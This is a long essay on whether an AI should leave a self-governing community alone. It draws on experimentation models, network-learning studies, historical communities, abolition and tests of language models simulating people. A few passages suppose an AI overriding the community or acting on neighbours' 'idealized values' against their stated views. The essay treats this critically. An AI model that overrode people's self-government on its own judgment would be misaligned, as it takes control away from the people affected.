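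But they also tried it less at the higher values of p (68% against 90% in pairs, 63% against 93% in threes), where trying was in each player's own interest whatever the others did. Free-riding cannot explain that, at least if people calculate correctly. Hoelzemann and Klein suggest that the players were aiming for the right range and missing it. The additional drop inside the free-riding range was statistically significant only in pairs. So people tried less when they could watch each other, but it is less clear how much of this was deliberate. *Strategic Experimentation in the Lab* (Boyce, Bruner and McKee, 2016), which reports an earlier experiment, also found both a general tendency to try too little and a strategic effect.

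Brütt (2025), in *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, got a very different result in an experiment with 384 students. She put them into anonymous pairs, with a new partner in each of 30 rounds. Each player decided, in two successive stages, how much of a €2 budget to invest in a project of unknown quality. A breakthrough paid €13 to both players. When partners could see each other's first investment, the theory predicted that they would invest only 10%, because a large investment that visibly fails discourages the partner from investing later. When they could not see it, the theory predicted 34%. They actually invested 71% when they could see it and 61% when they could not, both below the efficient amount of 100%.

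Brütt thinks players invested more when their partner could see the investment because they wanted to set an example and establish a norm of effort. The evidence for the effect of being seen is borderline (p = 0.058), but players' behaviour was very far from what theory predicts. Unlike the players in the Sydney experiment, Brütt's partners shared the proceeds, which may have made them feel like a team. A valley that has turned down the AI's guidance doesn't share its harvest with the outsiders who watch it, so the Sydney groups are probably the closer comparison.

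### What a self-governing district chooses to try

In these models, players choose how much to try but not what to try, whereas communities choose both. The economists Steven Callander and Bård Harstad therefore asked, in a 2015 journal article, whether self-governing districts would choose trials that are useful to each other, and found that they mostly would not.

The model in Callander and Harstad (2013), *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, has two districts that choose policies on a line. Each district has a different ideal policy and likes a policy less the further it lies from that ideal. First, each district chooses a policy to work on. Then each decides whether to experiment with its policy, which lowers its payoff by k. The experiment succeeds with probability p, and success makes the policy worth one unit more. Finally, each district sees both results and adopts either its own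 policy or its neighbour's.

If the districts cared about their joint welfare, each would work on a policy somewhat closer to its neighbour's ideal, because the neighbour might want to copy it. But each district also wants its neighbour to experiment, and the neighbour may prefer to wait and copy. A district can prevent this by making its own policy less attractive to copy. Callander and Harstad show that districts with moderately different ideals will do so even if it means working on a policy they like less than their ideal.

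Suppose p = 0.5, k = 0.3, the two districts' ideals are 0.5 apart, and the loss from a policy is half the square of its distance from the ideal. Callander and Harstad's formulas then imply that the districts would do best together by working on policies 0.25 apart. In equilibrium, the policies are 0.8 apart, which is further apart than the ideals. Both districts would be better off if each worked on its own ideal policy, but then neither could trust the other to keep experimenting.

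Surprisingly, self-governing districts do better with some disagreement, and with these numbers they do best when their ideals are about 0.63 apart. At that distance, copying is unattractive enough that each district experiments for itself, and neither has to distort its policy. But if the ideals are more than about 1.4 apart, neither district will adopt the other's policy, even if that policy succeeds and its own fails. The valley may be in this position. A community that rejects most of what its neighbours want could discover a great deal without finding anything they would adopt. Callander and Harstad cite evidence that successful policies spread mainly between similar American states.

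The model leaves out what Mill thought people could learn from bad examples, because neither district can learn from the other's failure whether its own policy will work. The strategic motive is also implausible for many real communities. A religious community, for example, is unlikely to choose its marriage rules to stop its neighbours from copying them. But even without such a motive, a community may teach its neighbours little, because it doesn't consider them when it decides how to live. Callander and Harstad make this point in reply to Justice Louis Brandeis, who in 1932 praised the American states as laboratories whose experiments pose no risk to the rest of the country. They argue that such experiments may also bring it no benefit.

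Their remedy is what Callander, in an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2015), calls a "clumsy central government", which lets the districts experiment and later imposes one policy on all of them. Each district wants its own policy to be chosen, so expecting a single policy can make districts experiment more and move their policies towards the centre. An idealized-value AI could promise something similar, but to keep the promise it would have to override the valley, and Callander and Harstad accept that imposing one policy is wasteful at the point when it happens. They also consider prizes, which residents could turn down. A large enough prize might still persuade the valley to live in whatever way outsiders found most instructive, which would somewhat weaken the self-government that the zone was supposed to protect.

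### Keeping an unpopular option alive

Connected groups can also go wrong when nobody free-rides, as the philosopher Kevin Zollman showed with a model. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor 2017) describes the model in detail and then criticizes it. In the model, a group of, say, ten doctors chooses between two drugs. The old drug cures 50% of patients. The new one cures 50.1%, but the doctors know only that its cure rate is either 50.1% or 49.9%. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug she currently thinks is better and shares the results with the colleagues she is linked to. Everyone then updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule.

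Only doctors who prescribe the new drug produce information about it, so if they all give it up, they will never discover their mistake. When every doctor hears from every other, one unlucky batch of results can put them all off at once. When each doctor talks only to her two neighbours in a ring, misleading results spread slowly, and somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug until better results come in. Zollman found that doctors in the ring took longer to agree but more often settled on the better drug.

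Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with different settings, at least 10,000 times each. When the new drug cured 51% of patients, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points. When it cured 52.5% or more, the advantage disappeared. Larger groups also benefited less from the ring. With 100 doctors and the original cure rates, the fully connected group chose the better drug 99.12% of the time and the ring 100%, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. The ring helped most when the drugs were nearly equal, there were few doctors, and each round produced little data; under easier conditions, it slowed the doctors down without improving their choices.

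A 2016 preprint of the paper (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner 2016) calls decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published version is more careful. It says that Zollman's effect might happen in real communities but that the authors are less confident that it regularly does, partly because nobody knows which real communities fall within the narrow range. Communities that try out ways of life resemble the hard cases in some respects. There are few of them, and a question about how to raise children may yield only one set of results per generation. Nobody knows whether the differences between good and bad ways of life are small.

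The case for protecting the valley doesn't depend on the ring. Rosenstock and colleagues point out that the doctors could avoid giving up too early if some of them stubbornly kept using the less popular drug while everyone went on sharing all their data. They also find that, in all the models they discuss, a group needs some diversity of belief for a time, as Zollman found. A traditional valley is very stubborn in this sense. So these models give more support to letting the valley keep its ways while everyone studies the results than to keeping communities ignorant of each other.

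This support lasts only while the question remains open. Once a group has enough data to know which drug is better, a stubborn doctor just cures fewer patients. Zollman's doctors go wrong because they always prescribe whichever drug looks better today and never use one to learn about it. A capable AI would see the value of continuing to test and could recruit volunteers for a deliberate trial. The valley adds something to such a trial if volunteers are hard to find, or if people who volunteer for a few years would not live as the residents do.

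### Experiments on who can see whose results

Several researchers have tested whether less connected groups find better solutions. They usually call a network efficient if information needs few steps to pass between members. *Copy or collaborate?* explains that the average path is shortest when everyone is linked to everyone and longest when the group is arranged in a line. In the easy test problems, every small improvement leads towards the single best answer. In the hard ones, people can reach a fairly good answer that no small change improves, even though a much better one exists.

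Rosenstock and colleagues cite an experiment by Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) in which people searched a space for spots with high payoffs. Less connected groups seemed to do better when the search was harder. This fits Zollman's idea and the finding that connections matter only when learning is difficult. In a hard search, a group that talks constantly may all settle on the first fairly good spot.

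*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* compares two studies with opposite results. In an earlier simulation by Lazer and Friedman, a group whose members were linked only to those nearby beat a fully connected group in the long run. When Mason and Watts (2012) tested eight different networks with real people, the efficient networks did better. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026), which gives AI agents the same kind of task, offers one explanation, that the people, unlike the simulated players, copied their neighbours only partially. *Social learning strategies* supports an explanation of this kind, because its simulations produce either result depending on how members learn from each other.

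Brackbill and Centola (2020), in *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, used a task closer to real work. They ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists looked for solutions to difficult statistical problems, and they varied how efficiently information could travel within each group. The groups with inefficient networks consistently found better solutions. Individuals improved their solutions step by step and adopted another solution only if it was better, and this behaviour can draw a well-connected group to one mediocre answer.

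These studies do not show that separation helps discovery in general. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups that include both people and AI systems, suggests that much of the dispute over which networks are better arises because some tasks reward a wide search and others reward improving the best answer so far. Choosing a way of life probably involves both kinds of task. A neighbour who wants to know how to store grain through the winter mostly needs to hear about the best method quickly. Someone who wonders whether children should grow up in large households may have to change work, housing and inheritance together before she can tell, and a society that copies the most successful existing way of life one step at a time may never try that combination.

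How outsiders copy the valley matters as much as whether they can observe it. Close connection does little harm if they take one practice, adapt it and keep looking elsewhere, but if they adopt whatever looks best this year, the valley is more useful to them with less contact. *Collaborative Spatial Learning* cites work by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer in which groups that communicated intermittently could outperform groups in constant contact, because the breaks let members explore on their own. For the valley, this might mean a full report every ten years instead of a live feed.

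### Groups that work apart and then combine what they know

The groups so far have been looking for one best answer, but useful practices often combine several older ones. Separate groups may be better at producing the parts. *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, a modelling study of contact between populations, cites an experiment in which some groups accumulated knowledge independently and then pooled it. These groups made successful combinations that the fully connected groups never found. When members of a group share everything from the start, they tend to specialize in the same things and so have less to combine later.

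Groups can also be too separate. According to *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture*, a review, modelling work suggests that an intermediate number of connections can be best, because everybody works on the same solution when there are too many and nobody combines the separate discoveries when there are too few. The review relates this to hunter-gatherers who live in separate camps and exchange knowledge from time to time. In one study it describes, the BaYaka used 32 medicinal plants, but no one person knew all of them.

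Simulations in *Cultural selection shapes network structure* show the same trade-off. More connected groups become more skilled but keep fewer kinds of skill, and the change comes suddenly when the average member has about five connections. *Social network architecture and the tempo of cumulative cultural evolution* adds that useful innovations spread faster and are less likely to die out in larger and more densely connected populations. A valley of a few thousand people might lose a good practice when the handful who know it die. If the residents agreed, an AI could reduce that risk by keeping records, without telling anyone how to live.

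This gives separate communities a value that the bandit models leave out. In those models, the valley is useful if its option is better. If practices combine, a valley that is worse off overall may still have one practice that others need. However, the benefit in the experiment came when the groups met. A protected zone that never exchanges anything with outsiders would contribute only what they could learn by watching.

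How much people can learn from others depends on what they can see. In one of the experiments in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, some players could learn exactly which resources went into an item that others had made, so they could easily reproduce it without knowing why it worked. Other players got only part of this information and had to work out the missing combinations themselves. The way people learned from each other strongly affected how much they accumulated over time.

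Something similar may be true of customs. The valley's residents might have a good way of settling quarrels but be wrong about why it works. Outsiders could still benefit if they copied all of it. But unlike a laboratory recipe, a custom such as the valley's rule for sharing farm work may not work equally well for everyone who follows it. Outsiders who don't know why the custom works cannot tell which parts they can leave out, and the residents may not know either.

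### Tasks with a known score

In each of these models and experiments, somebody fixed the measure of success in advance. The slot machine pays money, the drug cures patients, and the statistical model fits its data better or worse. A player who sees a better result can tell that it is better, which is why Brackbill and Centola could have people adopt only superior solutions. Instead of such a measure, the valley's neighbours have the residents' testimony, with all the doubts about adaptation and transformed preferences. They may look at the same evidence and disagree about whether the valley is doing well.

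Some parts of a way of life can be scored, at least roughly. Almost everyone would prefer fewer children to die and fewer quarrels to end in violence, so the findings should carry over best to such questions. They carry over less well to questions about piety, ambition or how much of a life to give to one's family. Callander and Harstad let districts want different policies, but even they assume that a success is worth one unit to any district that adopts the policy. Communities that disagree about what counts as success can't pool their results in this way.

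Without a score, a group might also settle too early for different reasons. In Zollman's model, doctors abandon the better drug because of unlucky data. People are more likely to abandon a way of life because it has become unfashionable or because an AI they trust advises against it. These pressures are probably no weaker than bad luck, but the experiments on networks did not measure them.

The players also never question whether the points are worth collecting, as Mill came to question Bentham's account of pleasure. To test whether separate communities help people discover that they were mistaken about what is valuable, an experiment would have to let players conclude halfway through that they had been collecting the wrong points, and the experimenter would need a way to tell whether they were right.

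## What outsiders have learned from real communities

Outsiders have to judge for themselves whether a real community did well and why, whereas an experimenter in a laboratory decides in advance what counts as a good result. The second premise of the argument about the AI is that outsiders can make these judgments and then use what they learn. They have tried to do so in some cases over the last two centuries.

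### New Lanark and New Harmony

Robert Owen managed the cotton mills at New Lanark, in Scotland, and the village that housed their workers. He believed people would produce more if they had better homes and more schooling, and that children who started work later would be more productive and work for more years. In *A New View of Society*, essays he published between 1813 and 1816, he presented the village as an experiment. According to Schliesser, it made him a great deal of money.

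The profit was useful evidence because people didn't need to share Owen's aims to understand it. A rival mill owner who cared nothing about his workers' characters could see that a mill could send children to school and still make money.

It was much harder to see why the village prospered, because Owen changed the housing, schooling, discipline and moral teaching together. He claimed to have confirmed his views by "multiplied experiments" over more than twenty years, but Schliesser points out that he shared neither his protocols nor his data. A similar trial by his father-in-law, Dale, might have served as a comparison, but Owen called it "partial", apparently because Dale had not fully controlled the villagers' surroundings. He also criticized Dale for leaving much of the supervision to others. If the results depended on close supervision by one unusually able manager, a neighbour who copied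 only the schools would probably be disappointed. Owen nevertheless declared his principles universal and proposed applying them to the whole nation from above.

New Lanark was also not a self-governing community. Owen taught the villagers his principles from an early age and expected them to accept these as their own. The village is therefore more like a valley the AI has taken over than one it has left alone. Outsiders could learn from it what a well-meaning ruler with a theory can do for people who depend on him for work and housing, but not how those people would have arranged their lives if he had let them.

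Later in life Owen turned to smaller communities organized from the bottom up, the most famous of which was New Harmony, in Indiana. Settlers arrived in 1825, and the venture fell apart within about three years. The failure was public but hard to interpret. The settlers had chosen to come, were not Owen's employees, and were supposed to govern themselves, so almost everything was different from New Lanark. An opponent of socialism could blame shared property, while a socialist could blame the settlers or Owen. Mill thought people could learn from bad examples, but when a whole community fails, they can see the consequences plainly and still not know which conduct produced them.

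### Mill on Mormon marriage and on trials of socialism

At the end of chapter 4 of *On Liberty*, Mill discusses a community much like the valley. Mobs in the United States had killed the founder of Mormonism and driven out his followers, who then settled in a desert. Many people in England openly said it would be right to send an expedition to make them conform, mainly because the Mormons practised polygamy.

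Mill says that nobody disapproves of polygamy more than he does. He thinks it directly violates the principle of liberty, because it chains one half of the community and frees the other half from any equal obligation. He would still leave the Mormons alone, provided they attack nobody and let dissatisfied members leave. He says they have settled where nobody else lived and don't ask other countries to recognize their marriages. When another writer proposes a "civilisade" against them, Mill replies that he is not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilized. He accepts that the Mormons' opponents may send missionaries and argue against similar doctrines at home.

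Mill's defense of leaving the Mormons alone is good support for a protected zone, but it does not rest on what outsiders might learn. He never suggests that English readers could discover anything about marriage by watching the Mormons. The one fact he calls instructive is that hundreds of thousands of people could believe a new revelation, which he considers an obvious fraud, in an age of newspapers, railways and the telegraph. His audience was hostile, and he could have used his promise that people who do not want liberty will benefit from allowing it to others. Presumably he left it out because he had already condemned polygamy on principle and did not expect a trial to change his mind. An AI that serves idealized values might likewise condemn the valley's marriage rules on principle and expect a trial to change nothing.

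Mill's account of the wives' consent also shows why consent can be a reason not to interfere and still be poor evidence of a good choice. He says the women enter these marriages as voluntarily as women enter any other kind. He explains this by customs that teach women to think marriage the one thing they need, so that many would rather be one of several wives than not be a wife at all. He is describing an adapted preference, though he does not use the term. An AI that followed Mill might have to respect the residents' choice while learning very little from it about whether they had chosen well.

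Mill also limits his tolerance to cases where "the sufferers by the bad law do not invoke assistance from other communities". A wife in a remote desert settlement might find it hard to ask for help or to leave. An AI could make both much easier without changing the community's rules, and outsiders could then give more weight to the fact that people stayed.

Mill relied much more on learning by trial when he wrote about socialism. In *Chapters on Socialism*, published in 1879 after his death, he distinguished revolutionaries who wanted to put a whole country's production under central control from socialists whose plans a village or township could try. He preferred the village schemes because a trial could show whether they worked, and they could spread gradually. A failed scheme would harm a few hundred or a few thousand people who had agreed to it, and other people could decide what to do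 after seeing the result.

Mill wanted to begin with a select population and extend the scheme to other people as their education allowed. That gives the trial its best chance of lasting, but it makes the result harder for outsiders to use. If two hundred committed socialists share their work fairly, people in an ordinary town still don't know whether their neighbors would shirk. Mill hoped education would eventually bring ordinary people up to the standard of the first members, but only another trial, with less exceptional people, could show whether it had.

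### What emancipation taught people about slavery

The abolition of slavery is the most important case in which people are supposed to have learned morality from practice. Elizabeth Anderson, who had earlier read Mill's own life as an experiment, made this claim in her 2014 *Lindley Lecture* at the University of Kansas, "Social Movements, Experiments in Living, and Moral Progress". She opens with John Newton, who wrote the hymn *Amazing Grace*, according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*. Newton had been a slave-ship captain who raped, tortured and killed people on his voyages. He was deeply religious and felt no scruples about any of it. He came to look back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously.

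Anderson attributes this blindness to power. Powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right until a social movement contests their claims and creates institutions and practices based on different norms. If people can live by the new norms, this helps vindicate the movement's moral claims. Anderson does not think progress is inevitable, since movements can be reactionary and can fail.

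Anderson wants practice as well as argument because argument had a poor record, even among opponents of slavery. In a podcast interview, *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (Prindle Institute for Ethics, 2018), she discusses the eighteenth-century philosopher Condorcet, who believed that slavery violated people's rights but proposed to free enslaved people so gradually that many born into slavery in his day would have remained enslaved for decades. He feared that immediate freedom would ruin the economy and the slaveholders. Yet he wanted women to have equal rights at once, because denying them those rights was a violation. Anderson attributes the difference to bias.

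Anderson thinks that the actions of enslaved people supplied evidence that the philosophers lacked. Slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Anderson replies that slaves were continually escaping north, while no comparable stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. Slaves also walked off plantations without passes, broke tools, and killed and roasted their owners' pigs. Each act in effect rejected the system, which matters to Anderson because she thinks morality is about principles that everybody can accept.

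Comparing the two streams gives better evidence than the testimony of people who happen to have left a community, because people went in only one direction, even though escape was dangerous. Neighbours could make the same comparison for the valley if residents were free to leave and outsiders were free to join. It would be less decisive, because people stay in a place for many reasons besides approving of it, and outsiders who know little about the valley might not think of moving there.

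After abolition, people could test their predictions about free labour. Anderson's related lecture, *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), examines the experiments with free labour that followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States. Freed people contested the terms of their work and so helped to settle what freedom meant. Anderson concludes that in every case they won more freedom than they would have had under a system based on the abstract arguments of many white abolitionists. Their participation also partly corrected racist beliefs about black people.

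A critic can object that calling this learning assumes that present beliefs are right. In her talk *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013), Anderson asks how anyone could know that the change was an improvement without begging the question. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, she compares the problem to a medical trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug. Researchers trust such trials more because the method corrects for wishful thinking. Similarly, she thinks people should have more confidence in moral conclusions reached after those at the bottom have been able to protest and resist. She doesn't claim that this guarantees the truth. Her answer avoids assuming the conclusion, although it assumes that the bias of the powerful is the main source of error.

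### How far the emancipation evidence goes

In principle, people in Britain were well placed to observe the abolition of slavery in the colonies as an experiment. Abolition took effect on August 1, 1834, in the West Indies, the Cape Colony and Mauritius, which together had more than 800,000 enslaved people. *Anti-Slavery after Emancipation* (VAHS 2013) describes how compulsory labour and physical punishment continued under a system of "apprenticeship". Reports of abuse appeared within a year, but official investigations faltered, and the leaders of both main parties regarded the terms of 1833 as a binding agreement with the planters.

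*Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that the Emancipation Act also forbade most of the tactics that freed people might have used to bargain for better terms, such as working slowly. Most British supporters of emancipation assumed that people who had been slaves would have to learn the value of wages and hard work. In *There Is in the Great Big Law Too Much Bad Little Law*, Matilde Cazzola calls the islands a testing ground for labour law and describes laws meant both to create a free labour market and to restrict it. People in London who wanted to know whether freed people would work without compulsion were therefore looking at places where much of it remained.

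The economic results were also ambiguous. History in Focus reports that emancipation fell short of expectations and that historians traditionally blamed the planters for clinging to wasteful methods, though since the 1970s other historians have described the planters as highly efficient managers. If historians still disagree about the cause after more than a century of research, a newspaper reader in the 1840s had little chance of identifying it correctly.

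Parliament passed the Act in 1833, before anybody had seen emancipation at work in the British colonies, so the results of emancipation there cannot explain why British opinion had already turned against slavery. Haiti was an earlier example of emancipation. Up to 1833, the practical side of Anderson's story consists mostly of resistance and protest, including petitions and a sugar boycott. These may well have taught people something, but protesting against a way of life is different from living in another one. Emancipation could later confirm or correct what people already believed, and it could influence people in countries that still had slavery.

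Alternatively, people may have had little to learn about the wrongness of slavery. In Asterisk's interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Leslie Brown compares slavery with eating animals, which he says people today know perfectly well is cruel and unnecessary but do because everyone does. He attributes the rise of British antislavery largely to the circumstances of the American Revolution. If Brown is right, people mainly became more willing to act against a wrong they already recognized, though Newton's lack of scruples suggests that not everyone recognized it. Still, critics can fairly say that Anderson draws a general lesson about moral progress from very few histories, and that slavery ended differently in different countries.

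Even if Anderson is right on every point, the case gives only limited support to leaving communities alone. The planters would have kept slavery if Parliament had let them, so outsiders could study emancipation in the West Indies only because Parliament overrode the planters' preferences. Slavery would have failed Mill's test for a protected zone anyway, because slaves could not leave. Anderson's evidence therefore supports protecting people who refuse the rules that others impose on them, and in the valley those people might be dissenters rather than the council of elders. It also counts against an AI redesigning the valley by reasoning alone, even with kind intentions, because the freed people's own part in the experiment led to a better result than their sympathizers had planned.

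### Communes, kibbutzim and the use of survival as a score

Social scientists who compare many communities need a measure that applies to all of them, and they have often used survival. A commune will probably not last if it cannot get its members to cooperate when each could leave the work to others. In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) used records of 83 nineteenth-century American communes to test the costly signalling theory of religion, which holds that rituals and taboos help members cooperate. The usual explanation is that accepting burdensome rules shows commitment, because someone who wanted only the benefits would not think the rules worth the trouble. Sosis and Bressler therefore compared the constraints and rituals each commune imposed with how long it lasted.

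Earlier research had generally found that religion helped communes survive, but Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, point out that this research typically compared only two variables at a time. They analysed 454 modern American communes and, after accounting for other differences, found that religion had no significant direct effect on whether a commune survived over a period beginning in 1995. Survival depended on how many people lived in the commune, whether it owned its land, and how long it had already lasted.

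This result shows how easily an outsider could draw the wrong lesson from visiting a few old religious communes. She might recommend shared faith to other communities when these communes had lasted because they owned their farms. But the result doesn't show that religion is irrelevant. If shared faith had helped some communes reach old age by 1995, comparing communes of the same age would hide part of its effect. Faith might also help a commune recruit members or buy land. And modern communes may differ from those of the nineteenth century.

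Survival is also a poor measure of whether people live well. A community may last because its members are happy, or because they would lose their homes, savings and families if they left. Rules that bind members more closely could make a community last longer whether or not they are happy. When unhappy people do leave, the average satisfaction of those who remain rises even though nobody's life there has improved. An outsider would need to know what happened to the people who left, but a visitor to the commune doesn't meet them.

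Members of Israel's kibbutzim traditionally owned property in common and received equal shares, and someone who left could not take a portion of the property with her. Many kibbutzim still exist but have given up equal pay, so their survival does not show that equality succeeded. Outsiders can learn from this change of policy, but it has more than one possible explanation. The members may have found equality unworkable, or they may have wanted to keep skilled people who could earn more outside. In the second case, equal pay might have lasted longer in a society that offered those people less.

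Even among four or five hundred communes, only a few may bear on a particular question, because they differ in so many ways. If the valley's neighbours want to know whether children do well in large shared households, most other communities will never have tried it, and those that have will differ in religion, wealth and the kind of people who join.

### Whether outsiders use what they see

The American slaveholders who most needed to learn from emancipation in other countries were the least influenced by it. As Anderson notes in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, most Latin American countries freed their slaves before the United States did. Britain's colonies had also done so decades earlier. The slaveholders still defended slavery. They had a great deal of money at stake, and they could point to the disappointing economic results in the West Indies.

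Sympathetic observers could be selective too. When American reformers gathered on August 1, 1854, to celebrate the twentieth anniversary of British emancipation, they drew different lessons from emancipation. Black activists such as Willis Hodges saw it as part of a continuing struggle for freedom and equality. Antislavery Republicans such as the newspaper editor Horace Greeley saw evidence that free labour was efficient, and the abolitionist Samuel May saw support for changing minds by moral appeal. These lessons are compatible, and each may have been partly right, but each also gave the speaker who drew it a reason to continue what he was already doing.

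Callander and Harstad cite evidence that successful policies spread mainly between similar American states. This could have two explanations. A state may copy states like itself because a policy that worked there is more likely to work at home, or its politicians may prefer to copy their allies, whatever the results were. If a policy fails, politicians who are learning from a similar state should drop the idea, whereas those who are following an ally may adopt it anyway. Under either explanation, neighbours are less likely to copy a valley that has rejected their way of life, since it is neither similar to them nor their ally.

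Practices sometimes spread to very different organizations, and one example on the University of Bath page is the campaign for a Living Wage. Faith groups and citizen activists began it, and it spread from voluntary organizations to private companies and public bodies. The Greater London Authority supported it, and political parties eventually did too. A wage floor is easy to copy because an employer can adopt it without changing anything else about how its staff live. But campaigners were pressing employers throughout, so we can't tell from its spread how many employers first checked whether it had worked elsewhere.

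Outsiders may also respond to a community for reasons that have little to do with learning. Anderson says that when television showed the violence used against civil rights protesters in the American South, people in the North were embarrassed. Northern businesses began pressing the southern branches of the big department stores to desegregate, partly because the publicity was bad for trade. Their pressure helped the protesters, but it doesn't show that the executives had learned anything about justice.

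The AI could reduce some of these problems in the valley's case. It could follow what happens to people who leave, publish failures as well as successes, and tell a neighbour which of the valley's rules seem to depend on the others. It would have more difficulty with neighbours who have an interest in ignoring the results. Since it acts on their idealized values, it might take account of a lesson they would accept if they were less biased. But then the AI, rather than the neighbours, would be learning from the valley, and they would benefit only through its decisions.

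Outsiders may learn from an experiment long after it is over. The interviewer in the Asterisk conversation with Brown has stopped eating pork and chicken because, he says, if he had lived in the eighteenth century, he would have wanted to be the kind of person who boycotted sugar. He drew that lesson from written history about two hundred years later and applied it to a question unrelated to slavery. A community's records could help people in the same way after the community had gone, but the people keeping them could not be sure which details a later reader would need.

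## How well AI systems predict people and moral change

Outsiders could learn from New Lanark and from emancipation only because people had lived through them. The third premise of the argument about the AI is that nobody, including the AI, could obtain such knowledge more easily, for instance by simulating a community. Researchers have started to test how well AI systems predict people, mostly using large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can be asked to answer as a particular person might. Most of the evidence concerns surveys and other short tasks. Predicting how somebody will answer a survey is much easier than predicting how a village with unusual marriage rules will fare over fifty years.

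### Survey answers and choices about money

For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then read each transcript and answered survey questions as that person. The simulated people reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), a later simulation study, repeats this result.

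That figure is easy to misread because many people answer such questions the same way. A 2026 revision of the study, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, shows how much of the accuracy comes from knowing the person.

| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics, such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
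| The interview | 69.4% |
| The interview and the person's other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting that everyone will give the most common answer is already about 75% as accurate as the participants' own retest. Using the interviews raises this to about 87%, and adding survey answers raises it to about 92%.

Some of the improvement comes from answers that were already in the transcript. Participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten, and for about four in ten they said something the model could infer it from. If a participant mentioned that she was a full-time student, for example, the model could guess that she had no supervisor at work. A model can learn a good deal from interviews about people as they are, but no participant could have told the interviewer what she would think after ten years in the valley.

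The same participants also played five games for money, deciding, for example, how much to give to a stranger or to a common fund. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulations built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants' own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. More detailed information about a person did not improve the predictions, and the simulated people were still too inclined to maximize their earnings. This weakness may not extend to every kind of behaviour, since Binz and colleagues' Centaur model (2025) has reproduced many findings about human cognition. But it matters for the valley, because a rule for sharing farm work survives only if enough people do their part when they could do less without being penalized.

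### Simulated people who are too much alike

Mill expected only a few people to improve on established practice, so a simulation with too few unusual people would be a poor substitute for his experiments. Earlier research on digital twins, which are simulated versions of particular people, found several problems of this kind, and Park and colleagues found them again with Opus 5.5. When the model had only people's demographics, the standard deviation of its answers was 70% of that of the real answers. The simulated people's opinions also followed their politics too closely. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.57, compared with 0.26 among the participants. These simulated people agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time, but with the people they represented only 61% of the time.

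Interviews and surveys helped, raising the spread to 87% of the real one and lowering the correlation with ideology to 0.38. The simulations agreed more often with the person they represented (73%) than with the generic simulation (64%). Park and colleagues further reduced most of the distortions by training a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions, but in the money games that model gave almost everyone the same answer.

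The improvement came from telling the model more about each person, not from using a newer model. Given only demographics, the older GPT-4o lost little of the spread, whereas Opus 5.5 lost 30%.

A simulation that is accurate on average can also be less accurate for a group like the valley's residents. Using interviews and surveys narrowed the gaps in accuracy between people with different levels of education and income, but the gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 percentage points. That difference is small, but all the participants were adults in the United States who answered in English, and people whose families had lived apart for generations might be much harder to simulate.

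### Results of short experiments

A simulation can get individuals wrong and still predict how a change would affect people on average, which is often what the valley's neighbours want to know. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024) tested this on 70 American survey experiments, which show people different material and compare their answers. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to respond as representative samples of Americans would, then compared the simulated effects with the real ones. Across 476 effects, the correlation was 0.85, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have read about.

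The version of *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* that *Nature* published in 2026 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects. In a commentary, the economist Steve Bickley puts the overestimate at a factor of about two. On a separate set of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations between predicted and measured effects were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Park and colleagues found that their best-informed simulations with Opus 5.5 overstated effects much more, by a median factor of 4.9, although they tested only five experiments.

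GPT-4 was therefore better at ranking options than at estimating how much difference each would make. A neighbour considering reorganizing a school needs to know the size of the benefit, because even the best option may not be worth doing. Bickley also notes that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, another study of simulated participants, likewise concludes that they can't reliably replace real ones, though they sometimes come close.

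Training AI models on past experiments helps them predict people's answers in new ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Their strongest model's predictions for studies it had never seen were 36% better aligned with the distribution of people's answers.

The most impressive results come from asking newer models directly for a forecast, without simulating participants. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models the plans that economists had registered before running their studies, which were almost all randomized trials. She then compared the models' forecasts with results that became public after each model's reported training cutoff. GPT-6 Astra, the most recent model, made 862 forecasts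 about 21 papers. Vivalt expressed every effect in standard deviations to compare outcomes measured in different units.

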